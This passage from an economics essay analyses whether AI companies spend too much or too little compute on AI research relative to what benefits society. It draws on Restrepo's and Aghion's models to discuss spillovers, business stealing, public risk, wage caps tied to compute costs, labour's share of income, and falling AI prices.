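A company chooses how much of its AI labour to spend on improving AI for its own benefit, and this share can be too high or too low for society. The company ignores gains that spread to rivals and their customers, which leads to too little research. But it also counts business taken from rivals as a gain, although the rivals lose the same business, and it may ignore risks to the public, both of which lead to too much research.

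Suppose a company moves ten units of compute from serving to research for a year and gives up $100 of sales. The table gives the value of the results in two invented cases.

| | Research that rivals can easily copy | Research in a close race |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work from the company's own chips | $70 | $70 |
| Business taken from rivals | $10 | $50 |
| Sales given up | −$100 | −$100 |
| Company's net gain | −$20 | $20 |
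| Gains that spread to others | $60 | $20 |
| Expected harm to the public | −$10 | −$10 |
| Society's net gain, without the business taken from rivals | $20 | −$20 |

A company overvalues research whenever the business it takes from rivals, plus the harm to the public, exceeds the gains that spread to others. It then does research that society would be better off without. When the gains to others are larger, the company undervalues research and turns down work that would benefit society.

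A higher estimate of harm can also reverse the answer. If the expected harm in the first case were $40 instead of $10, society would lose $10 if the company switched to improving AI. Continuing to serve customers would then be the right choice for society, though the company would be making it for other reasons. A small chance of a very large accident could easily add $30 to the expected harm, and it's much harder to estimate than sales.

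The same effects appear in the square-root example from the section on rivals. Copying cut the company's best research share from 29% to 12%, because the company lost income to whoever copied its work. Society doesn't lose that income, and copying puts the improvement to use on more chips, so the best share for society would be at least 29%, leaving aside public risks. Strong racing raised the company's best share to 48%, but taking customers from a rival creates no extra output, so racing doesn't raise the best share for society.

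AI research produces large gains that spread to other developers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, now takes about a seven-hundredth of the compute it took then. Most developers who benefit did little of the research. But racing is probably also strong at the frontier, where companies compete for customers who want the best model. A subsidy for research would help in the first case in the table and do harm in the second, so a government would have to know which kind of research it was paying for.

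*GATE* lets users correct for gains that spread to others by setting a number, ξ, that reduces the return the planner sees. If ξ is 2, the planner treats research as if it had half its true effect, and so invests too little in it. The model has no matching correction for business taken from rivals or for public risk, so it can't show companies doing too much research.

Business stealing can also discourage research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues find that if innovation still needs some human work, AI could slow or even end growth by making it easier to take business from inventors, who would then have less reason to invest. Business stealing can therefore lead a company both to compete for its rivals' customers now and to give up research whose profits it expects rivals to take later.

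### The best share for society

Restrepo derives the share of compute that society should use for science in the long run. It is

g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. ρ is the rate at which society discounts future well-being, and γ measures how reluctant people are to consume less now in order to have more later.

| Growth of compute (g) | β | ρ | γ | Best share for science |
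|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 3% | 1 | 48% |
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 43% |
| 30% | 3 | 3% | 1 | 23% |
| 30% | 1 | 3% | 2 | 24% |

The discount rate matters much less in Restrepo's model than in the company's open-ended plan, where raising the rate by eight percentage points cut the best research share from 57% to 29%. A higher research share made efficiency grow permanently faster in that plan, but in Restrepo's model it raises only the level of technology. The long-run growth rate depends only on β and the growth of compute.

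He also finds that an economy with a lot of catching up to do in science should start above the long-run share and reduce it over time, a milder version of doing research first and using the results later. But his formula covers all of science in a world where AI can already do every job, so it isn't a target for the share that today's companies should devote to improving AI.

### Wages

In Restrepo's model, once AI can do a job, the worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work took four chip-hours, at the $5.30 per chip-hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the cap would be $21.20 an hour. If research halved the compute needed, the cap would fall to $10.60. If a shortage instead raised chip rents by 30%, the cap would rise to about $27.60. A company's research share can therefore affect wages in two ways. Research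 lowers the cap by making AI more efficient, but it also uses chips that production could use, which makes compute more expensive and raises the cap.

In this model, workers as a group still earn more than they did before AI. Restrepo argues that a small group could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, somebody would already have organised this if it raised total output, so these workers must be producing at least as much where they are. The argument fails if the old way of working also needs land or energy that AI has made scarce, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

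Some workers suffer losses that don't show in the average. If compute is the main limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If algorithms are the limit and chips are plentiful, a breakthrough can let AI take over a task at once, and wages drop suddenly for people who have no other task to move to. The chip shortage of 2026 looks more like the first case, but the capacity on order could change that.

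In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages rise, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together about 10^21, so eight billion brains still have far more computing power than the computers. If the computers' power doubled every seven months, as AI compute has since 2022, it would match that of the brains in roughly nine to thirteen years, and labour's share could then be at most a half. That pace probably won't last so long, and nobody knows how closely operations in a brain correspond to operations on a chip.

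In Aghion and colleagues' model, workers keep two-thirds of income because some essential work always needs people. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the essential work, and people may keep only jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. A forecast of labour's share of income therefore depends less on how many tasks AI takes over than on whether the tasks left to people are essential.

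These results come from economic models, and no economy is close to the conditions those models describe. So far, AI companies don't appear to be replacing their workers en masse. Anthropic kept hiring while Claude took over its coding, but the company was growing so quickly that its hiring is weak evidence about employment elsewhere.

### Prices and who gets the income

The effect on prices is easier to observe. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Chip rents had risen earlier that year, so the fall came from better models and software rather than cheaper compute.

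Customers of other industries will notice less of this. If AI work makes up 5% of the cost of a legal service, a 13-fold fall in its price reduces the total cost by less than 5%. Prices will fall much further only where AI takes over most of the work and competition makes firms pass on the saving. Things that still need people would then become more expensive relative to everything else, as in Aghion and colleagues' model.

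In Restrepo's model, most income eventually goes to the owners of compute. He suggests either taxing it to pay everyone a basic income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. The owners of compute aren't necessarily the companies that develop AI. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was about 57% of its revenue, and much of that went to cloud companies, chip makers and their lenders. How far this concentrates income depends on who owns shares in those businesses, because workers get some of the money back only if they have savings invested in them, for example through a pension fund.
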